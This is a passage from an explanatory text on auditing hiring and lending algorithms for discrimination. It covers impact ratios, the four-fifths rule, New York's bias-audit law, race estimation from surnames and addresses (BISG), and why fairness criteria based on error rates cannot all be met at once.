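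A ratio of 1 does not guarantee fair treatment. If the invented firm selected its 200 qualified As and chose 200 Bs by lottery, both groups would have a selection rate of 40%. But only about 80 of the chosen Bs would be qualified, and about 120 qualified Bs would be rejected.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies adopted to govern tests, interviews and other ways of choosing staff. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. In its example, an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of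 American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the White rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the last is below four-fifths, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

An auditor can reach a different result by comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates. Another of the agencies' examples is an employer that disqualifies anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet the policy excludes Hispanic people two and a half times as often. The agencies would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and the difference matters in practice. A tool that selects at least 80% of every group can never fail the four-fifths rule,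 however much its rejection rates differ. When selection rates are low, a small gap can fail the rule. An employer that selects 5% of one group and 3.5% of another has a ratio of 0.7, although the gap is only 1.5 percentage points.

The same calculation works for loans, although the guidelines concern employment. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation using only credit scores, the lender refused 43% of Black or Hispanic applicants and 31% of White applicants, but the impact ratio was still 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold.

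Under the guidelines, an employer first examines the whole selection process for a job and, with some exceptions, examines the separate stages only if the overall result shows adverse impact. This catches gaps that an audit of one tool would miss. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* warns that small biases in individual algorithms can accumulate. Three tools in a row, each with a ratio of 0.9 against the same group, have a combined ratio of 0.73. But the overall result can also hide a first stage that disadvantages a group if a later stage favours that group, even though the later stage doesn't help the people already rejected.

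The rule's official status is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) was still extending this approach to assessing adverse impact in AI selection tools. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC then sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that final action is planned for November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027. Employers would still have reason to calculate the ratio, because rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes.

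### Chance and sample size

When few people apply, a low ratio can be due to chance. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for White, reversing the gap. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these numbers alone.

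A significance test estimates how surprising a gap would be if the tool had the same underlying selection rate for both groups. The usual version divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

$$z = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here r is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants, and r̄ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The US Labor Department's OFCCP, which oversees federal contractors, used this as its standard test for pools of 30 or more people and counted a z of 2 or more, in either direction, as significant. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 1 in 20 audits.

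In the agencies' example, z is 0.5, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and 100 times as many applicants, z would be 5.1. For the invented firm, z is 5.4. OFCCP generally did not pursue an employer over a ratio below 0.8 unless the gap was also statistically and practically significant.

A gap that fails the test may still be real. The agencies chose a rule of thumb over significance tests because a test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large difference. Auditors therefore need to know in advance how many applicants would be enough. The formula given by Singh, Xia and colleagues for the total number of applicants, with the usual settings, is

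$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\dfrac{r_A(1-r_A)}{w} + \dfrac{r_B(1-r_B)}{1-w}}{(r_A-r_B)^2}$$

where w is group A's share of the applicants. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the assumed size. For true selection rates of 20% and 15%, as in the agencies' example, the audit would need these numbers:

| Group B's share of applicants | Total applicants needed | Of whom in group B |
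|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1,800 | About 900 |
| 20% | About 2,600 | About 530 |
| 2% | About 20,500 | About 410 |

The agencies' imaginary employer had 100 applicants. A wider gap can be detected with far fewer applicants than a narrow one. About 260, half from each group, would be enough to detect the gap between the invented firm's rates of 40% and 24%. Tests that depend on labels can require more people. In Singh, Xia and colleagues' analysis of an income-prediction model, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

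### New York's version for tools that give scores

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) require auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 can comply.

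Many tools only produce a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these, auditors calculate a scoring rate for each group. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, defines this rate as the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

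The median can be a poor substitute for an employer's actual cutoff. In the earlier example of an unreliable test, predicted ability averaged 50 in both groups but was less spread out in group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so New York's impact ratio would be 1. At the firm's cutoff of 70, 8% of group A and 3% of group B pass, and the ratio is about 0.37. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores.

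### Pooling different jobs

An auditor short of data may be tempted to add several jobs together, but this can hide a gap or even reverse it. Suppose the invented firm uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1 (highest rate) |

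Group B fails the four-fifths rule in each job, yet has the higher selection rate overall, because most of its members applied for the job that accepts a larger share of applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Group A's overall selection rate is exactly 0.8 times Group B's, which meets the four-fifths rule, so an audit of the pooled figures would find no adverse impact against either group.

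The auditor can still use all 800 applicants by comparing the groups within each job and then adding up the results (the Mantel–Haenszel method). If each job's overall selection rate had applied to both groups, 165 Bs would have been selected instead of 150. This shortfall of 15 gives a z of 2.7, whereas Job 2 alone gives 1.1.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the selection rate is 60% for both groups in one job and 20% for both in another. If 300 of 400 applicants from group A apply for the first job and 300 of 400 from group B apply for the second, with the remaining 100 in each group applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Whether this ratio is misleading depends on how people came to apply for each job. If the firm's own software steered group B towards the second job, the pooled ratio would reflect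 a real harm that doesn't show in the separate ratios.

New York allows auditors to pool data from different jobs and from different employers that use the same tool. Employers set different cutoffs, so a pooled result may not describe any one of them. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website, and they note that in theory the audit could include none of it.

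### Applicants whose group nobody recorded

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and auditors usually leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 applicants in group A (25%) and 84 of 400 in group B (21%), so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.84. It also selects 40 of 200 applicants whose group the firm does not know. If the 40 selected all belong to group A and the 160 rejected all belong to group B, the ratio falls to 0.47. If the reverse is true, it rises to 1.58.

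| | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the 200 | 100 of 400 (25%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.84 for B |
| Worst case for group B | 140 of 440 (31.8%) | 84 of 560 (15%) | 0.47 for B |
| Worst case for group A | 100 of 560 (17.9%) | 124 of 440 (28.2%) | 0.63 for A |

The data are consistent with serious adverse impact against either group. An auditor could estimate the missing information from names and addresses, but the estimates would introduce errors of their own.

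Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for real audits. New York requires an audit to state how many people it left out for lack of group data, but not how many of them the tool selected. The researchers therefore had to allow for every possibility. If x people are of unknown group, the selection rate of a group with a known applicants and s known selections lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

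The lower figure is the group's selection rate if all the unknown people belong to it and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure is the rate if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. Gerchick and colleagues then divided both by the published rate of the most selected group. In the invented example, group B's rate would lie between 14% and 47%, and its ratio between 0.56 and 1.89. If auditors also reported that the tool selected only 40 of the 200 unknown people, group B's highest possible rate would fall from 47% to 28%, which is a good reason to require them to publish that number.

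In the real audits, 70% of the ratios with bounds could have been below 0.8. This percentage reflects the uncertainty from missing data and is not an estimate of how many tools fail. It assumes that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group being examined, which cannot be true for every group at once. When a group has few known applicants, a few missing answers make almost any ratio possible. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 dropped to 28%. They considered that assumption unlikely to hold, based on earlier research on how employers collect such data, so neither percentage establishes how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

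### What New York's published audits contain

Between July 2023 and early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 published reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. None of the audits dealt solely with promotion tools, so they provide little evidence about promotion.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's rate. The others had no clear pattern. Chance alone would produce some low ratios, because an audit can cover seven racial groups and 14 combinations of race and sex, many of them small. The highest group's rate may also be high by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio.

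In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, which makes it impossible to check those audits for the reversals that pooling can cause.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, as may happen with a new tool. But one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another case the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real people.

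By definition, the ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor compared every group with the one that had the highest rate among groups making up more than 2% of the data, so a smaller group with a higher rate got a ratio above 1. For two of the tools, which looked for plagiarism and analysed images, being "selected" was bad for the applicant, so readers would have to interpret the ratios the other way round.

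JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that contained identical figures, and Gerchick and colleagues think the reports probably drew on the same analyses. The rules permit this, but it means that the 116 audits amount to fewer than 116 separate tests. Some companies made broad claims despite these problems. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where group data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

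For an earlier study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. Eighteen employers had posted audits, which came to 13 different reports after duplicates were removed. Only nine of the 386 ratios in these reports, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. The later figure of 53% is a share of audits rather than ratios, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. The 13 reports had about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

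New York City lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The sample sizes needed for such small groups explain why the city allows this, but the audits may never detect discrimination against them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since a ratio below 0.8 could help somebody sue. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit with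 low ratios before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of the tools in use, but nobody can calculate by how much without the unpublished audits.

### People who never reach the tool

An impact ratio covers only the people the auditor counts as applicants. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to a firm, and a screening question removes 200 of the Bs but none of the As. The firm's model then selects 200 of the 500 As and 120 of the remaining 300 Bs. Both rates are 40%, so an audit of the model alone finds an impact ratio of 1. Across the whole process, however, the firm selects 40% of As and only 24% of Bs, which is a ratio of 0.6.

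An auditor with the full application records can find that gap by starting the count earlier. People who never applied are harder to account for. Brookings notes that algorithms that distribute job adverts can be biased against young women for jobs in science and technology, and against older candidates. If the 200 Bs had never seen the advert, the firm would have no record of them, and even an audit of its whole process would give a ratio of 1. An audit can also easily miss applicants who drop out, because under the 1978 guidelines anyone who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts as an applicant. That presumably includes someone who gives up on an online assessment that works badly with a screen reader.

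Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. If an employer has kept no records of its selections, the enforcement agencies may compare its workforce with the local labour market. An auditor can similarly compare the applicant pool with that market, but needs a reasonable estimate of who was qualified and looking for work.

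Changes in who applies can also make an employer look worse. If the invented firm ran a recruitment drive that brought in 500 more Bs, 100 of them qualified, a perfectly accurate model would select 300 of 1,000 Bs and 200 of 500 As. Group B's ratio would fall from 1 to 0.75, although the firm had selected 100 more Bs and treated nobody unfairly. The guidelines make an exception for recruitment programmes that produce an unusual pool of applicants, but an auditor who sees only the tool's results would not know about the drive.

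## Estimating race or sex when nobody recorded it

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each, but for most kinds of loan the lender hasn't asked. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lists a few exceptions, such as tests that a lender runs on itself. The largest exception is mortgages, because another law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, but Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that for credit cards, car loans and student loans it also hampers regulators and lenders' own compliance staff in finding discrimination.

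Employers can ask, but applicants can decline to answer, and some employers prefer not to know.

### Combining a surname with an address

The usual remedy is to estimate each person's race from their surname and address. Health researchers developed the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and US regulators later adopted it for lending. Its formula is

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname}) \times P(\text{place}\mid\text{race})$$

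The auditor works out the product on the right for each race, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.4% of all Bs in the country and 0.1% of all As. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for B and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.0016 ÷ 0.0022, or about 73%, compared with 40% from the surname alone.

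The surname figures come from the US census. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that the latest tables, released in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames, each held by at least 100 people. About 10% of Americans have a surname that is not on the list, and for them BISG uses only the racial mix of the place where they live. In Florida and North Carolina, 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6–11% of White voters.

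The formula also assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Relatives with the same surname often live near each other, and Korean and Vietnamese Americans, whom the census groups together as Asian, tend to have different surnames and live in different areas.

A version called BIFSG adds first names. An auditor can estimate sex similarly, from the share of people with a given first name who are women, but most research concerns race.

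### Assigning people to groups or weighting them

The auditor now has a probability for each person and needs a selection rate for each group. One option is to set a threshold, such as 80%, assign each person to the group whose probability is above it, and leave out anyone who has no probability that high. The other is to weight people by probability, so the applicant above would count as 0.73 of a person in group B and 0.27 in group A.

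Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. In their first example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Seventy As and 30 Bs live in a rich neighbourhood, where the lender approves everyone. The other 30 As and 70 Bs live in a poor one, where it refuses everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who has only addresses and uses a threshold of 50% labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

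In their second example, the neighbourhoods are the same as in the first, but the lender approves 70% of As and 80% of Bs in the rich one, and 20% of As and 30% of Bs in the poor one. The table adds the result of weighting to both examples. It also adds the invented firm, whose model selects 40% of As and 24% of Bs wherever they live. For that firm, 80% of As and 20% of Bs live north of the river.

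| What drives the decisions | True gap | Gap using a threshold | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood, with Bs favoured over A neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Group only (the invented firm) | 16 | 9.6 | 5.76 |

Weighting gives the right answer if As and Bs with the same address do equally well. It understates the gap if As do better than their B neighbours, and overstates it if Bs do better. The threshold method has a second source of error, because it estimates each group's results from the places where that group is most common. If those places differ in income, the method can exaggerate the gap even when the lender treats neighbours alike.

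The weighted figure for the invented firm, 5.76 points, matches the gap that reappeared when the firm's developer deleted the group column but kept the address. The auditor relies on the same correlations that let a model discriminate without knowing anyone's group. But the model may have better correlations to draw on, because it can use the whole résumé, while the auditor has only a name and an address.

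Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. Using location alone, the threshold method overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, because approval rates were lower in areas with more Black or Hispanic residents. Weighting understated the gaps, because most applicants lived in areas where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

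In *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, Zhang (2018), who worked at a US bank regulator, proposed assigning each person to their most likely group, which leaves nobody out. Zhang found that the method estimated racial gaps in mortgage pricing more accurately than those then in use. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), summarizing the study in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, say it still tended to overstate the gaps.

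### How wrong the estimates are

*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG labels 15.1% of Florida voters incorrectly and often labels people from racial minorities in affluent areas as White. The error rate for one group can be much higher than the overall rate. Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names against the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. It was right for 81% of all voters, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black, and 32% as White. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so a surname is a weaker indicator of whether someone is Black than of whether they are Hispanic or Asian.

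Xin and colleagues then matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when race was self-reported. Mislabelling alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, because each estimated group contains members of the other. But the gap by estimated race was $3.42. Where voters live affects both their premiums and their estimated race, as in the first example in the table, and here that widened the gap more than mislabelling narrowed it.

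In small-business lending, by contrast, BISG understated the racial gap. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants to an online loan marketplace. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points using BISG, but 2.3 points when the researchers classified applicants by their LinkedIn photographs. Photographs are not a perfect record of race either, but they matched self-reported race much better than BISG did in a separate set of borrowers.

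Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may have adapted to the test. A lender that knows regulators use BISG can shrink its measured gap by approving more applicants who have typically Black surnames and addresses but are not Black. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since mislabelling alone can shrink a measured gap.

### Why the data give only a range

An auditor cannot tell from the estimates alone which of these errors has occurred. The lender's file links decisions to surnames and addresses, and the census links surnames and addresses to race, but neither dataset links decisions to race. Kallus and colleagues prove that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, many different racial gaps in decisions are consistent with both datasets.

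For the invented firm, the auditor knows from the census that the 500 applicants north of the river include 400 As and 100 Bs, and from the firm's file that the model selected 184 of them. Those 184 could include anywhere from none to all of the 100 Bs. South of the river there are 100 As and 400 Bs, and the model selected 136 people, so between 36 and 136 of them are Bs. In total, the model selected between 36 and 236 of the 500 Bs, so the true gap could be anything from 49.6 points in favour of group A to 30.4 points in favour of group B. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of worst-case calculation for missing answers in New York, but here all the answers are missing.

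Better proxies narrow the range. If 95% of As and 5% of Bs lived north of the river, the gap would have to be between 4.4 and 24.4 points in favour of group A. The auditor would still not know its exact size, but could be certain which group the model favoured. Kallus and colleagues show how to calculate such ranges for selection rates and error rates, and how to narrow them with extra assumptions that the auditor can state openly.

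### The case against Ally

The best-known dispute over estimated race concerns car loans. Ally, a US lender, bought loan contracts from car dealers. It let dealers add a markup to a customer's interest rate and paid them for it. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages. Ally also paid an $18 million penalty, according to American Banker. The CFPB's *Ally settlement administrator will contact eligible borrowers soon* reports the finding that between April 2011 and December 2013, the policy led Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers to pay more than similar White borrowers.

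Ally's process for evaluating contracts did not include customers' race or ethnicity, as the company noted in *Ally Financial Statement on Auto Financing Consent Orders* (Digital Dealer, 2013), so the agencies relied on BISG to make their case. The car dealers' trade association immediately questioned the method. In 2015 the staff of a Republican-led House committee published the first of three critical reports, with "junk science" in its title. Critics could also cite research showing that BISG overstated gaps in mortgage data.

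That research does not show that the Ally estimate was too high, because the direction of the error depends on how the auditor uses the probabilities and on whether markups differed mainly between neighbourhoods or within them. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explained how the agency calculated the probabilities and tested them on mortgage applicants whose race was known. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer point out in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) that it did not explain how the agency used those probabilities to estimate a gap. Ally agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings, so no trial tested the figures.

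### Newer methods

Fisher and colleagues propose using regression to separate the groups instead of weighting people. For the invented firm, let a and b be the selection rates of the two groups. If address makes no difference within a group, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 36.8\% \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 27.2\%$$

The left-hand equation describes applicants north of the river and the right-hand one describes those south of it. Solving them gives a = 40% and b = 24%, which are the true rates. But the same method gives approval rates of 175% and −75% for the lender that decides by neighbourhood alone. An auditor would notice that those figures are impossible, but a milder effect of neighbourhood could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

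*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents BIRDiE, a surname-based method that allows place to affect the outcome. It recovers the true gap if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, place and other recorded details. Fisher and colleagues' method can also use surnames alone. In a partly simulated test on 2023 Los Angeles mortgage data, their method had a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in the Black–White impact ratio, compared with 10.6 for ordinary weighting. Part of the improvement came from also adjusting the race probabilities for income.

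In hiring, it is risky to assume that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race. If a résumé tool marks people down for having a surname typical of group B, a member of group B with a surname typical of group A escapes the penalty.

Marriage can also break the assumption, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, found that among voters in six southern states, BIFSG correctly classified 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men, and 79% of Hispanic women and 86% of Hispanic men. In North Carolina, it identified only 11% of Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, but 51% when Dasanaike used their earlier surnames. An audit that combines race and sex, as New York's rules require, would therefore be less reliable for Asian and Hispanic women than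 for men of the same race.

Other recent work improves the probabilities themselves. Dasanaike and Imai trained a model to predict race from full names. It learns which names resemble each other, so it can also make predictions for names missing from the census tables. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they estimated each racial group's share of voters in North Carolina neighbourhoods.

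| Group | Unlisted surnames: BISG | Unlisted surnames: full-name model | All voters: BISG | All voters: full-name model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Black | 10.0 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Hispanic | 12.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Asian | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The gains are large for people with unlisted surnames but small overall, because the new model doesn't change the estimates for everyone else. The main difficulty in identifying Black voters is that they share common surnames with White voters, which a longer list of names doesn't solve.

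*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) estimates race without census surname tables. It uses a language model to list surnames typical of each group, then combines the lists with data on where the groups live. The location data correct some of the lists' mistakes. For example, the model listed "Lee" as an Asian surname, but most Floridians called Lee are White or Black. The method produced gap estimates close to those from BISG, and it could extend audits to countries and ethnic groups that have no surname tables. As with BISG, estimating a gap from its probabilities remains a problem.

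### Asking applicants or matching records

A lender can avoid estimating applicants' race or sex by asking them. The Federal Reserve (2003) described an exception to Regulation B that lets lenders collect this information for a self-test that meets certain conditions. Chen, Kallus and colleagues add that applicants answer voluntarily, on the understanding that the lender will use their answers only to check compliance. EU law also permits some processing of sensitive data to check for bias.

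Even a partial set of answers links decisions directly to race, a link missing from Kallus and colleagues' two datasets, although people who answer may differ from those who don't. An auditor could use these answers to check whether BISG overstates or understates the gap at that lender. The sample would have to be large enough and include both refused and approved applicants.

Another option is to match the lender's file with an outside record of race. Six southern states, for instance, record voters' self-reported race, though such a match would miss everyone who is not registered to vote. The lender and the record holder could use encryption to calculate each group's approval rate without seeing each other's individual records, but Chen, Kallus and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure methods for doing this were still lacking. Even with encryption, a match may fail if, for example, the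 lender's file has a woman's married name and the outside record has her earlier one.

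## Comparing error rates when the recorded outcomes are biased

An auditor who knows each applicant's group can compare error rates as well as selection rates. An error-rate test compares how often a model's predictions disagree with the labels for each group. Unlike an impact ratio, it can distinguish a tool that rejects unqualified people from one that rejects qualified people, but only if the labels correctly record who was qualified.

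### What the tests compare

Suppose the invented firm trains a model that predicts its managers' marks well but not perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "suitable" and selected | 160 | 96 |
| Marked "suitable" but rejected | 40 | 24 |
| Marked "unsuitable" but selected | 40 | 24 |
| Marked "unsuitable" and rejected | 260 | 356 |
| True positive rate | 160 of 200 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
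| False positive rate | 40 of 300 (13%) | 24 of 380 (6%) |
| Precision | 160 of 200 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a good label whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a bad label whom it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who have a good label.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two standards based on these rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, and equalized odds requires the same false positive rate as well. The firm's model meets equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

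Calibration concerns the scores before anyone applies a cutoff. A model is calibrated if, in every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have a good label, and likewise for every other score. A recruiter can then interpret a score the same way for applicants from any group.

Hardt and colleagues tested their standards on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in roughly the next two years. With one cutoff for everybody, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people who would not default. A single cutoff earned a simulated lender 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equalized odds earned less than equal opportunity because the lender could judge every group only as accurately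 as it could judge the group with the least informative scores. The last three standards required cutoffs that differed by race, which US fair-lending law does not allow.

### Why a model can't pass every test

The share of a group with a good label is its base rate, which in the firm's record is 40% for group A and 24% for group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how a group's base rate, p, ties the other measures together:

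$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{true positive rate}$$

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise group B's false positive rate to 13%, the firm would have to select about 51 Bs marked "unsuitable" instead of 24, which would lower precision for group B from 80% to 65%.

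Chouldechova wrote about Compas, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both findings were correct. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, so a tool that was equally precise for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both.

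*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people with good outcomes, and equal average scores across the two groups for people with bad outcomes. A model can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those exceptions is close to true. The proof also covers scores that people assign without an algorithm.

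Both exceptions apply to the invented firm. 40% of each group was actually qualified, so a model could have passed every test if the labels had been correct. The tests conflict in the firm's figures only because 80 labels are wrong. A model that predicted the recorded labels perfectly would also pass every test, even though some of those labels are wrong.

### A model that copies the record

The model from the section on selection rates copies the managers' marks exactly, so it passes every error-rate test that uses those marks as the correct outcomes. But it identifies only 120 of the 200 qualified members of group B, so its actual true positive rate is 60% for that group, compared with 100% for group A.

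Now suppose that the managers had been accurate, and only 120 Bs had been qualified in the first place.

| | Biased managers | Accurate managers |
|---|---|---|
| Bs marked "suitable" | 120 of 500 | 120 of 500 |
| Bs the model selects | 120 | 120 |
| Group B's impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True positive rate for B, by the record | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate for B, by the record | 0% | 0% |
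| Bs who were qualified | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified Bs the model rejects | 80 | 0 |

An auditor never sees the last two rows. The firm's file, including every applicant's features, could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on that file can distinguish them. The truth could also lie in between. For example, there could be 160 qualified Bs, of whom the managers missed 40.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) describes the same problem in lending. If a lender's records wrongly list creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, an equal-opportunity test leaves them out of the group it counts as deserving a loan. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, notes that researchers writing about fairness measures commonly acknowledge that labels may be biased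 but rarely measure the bias.

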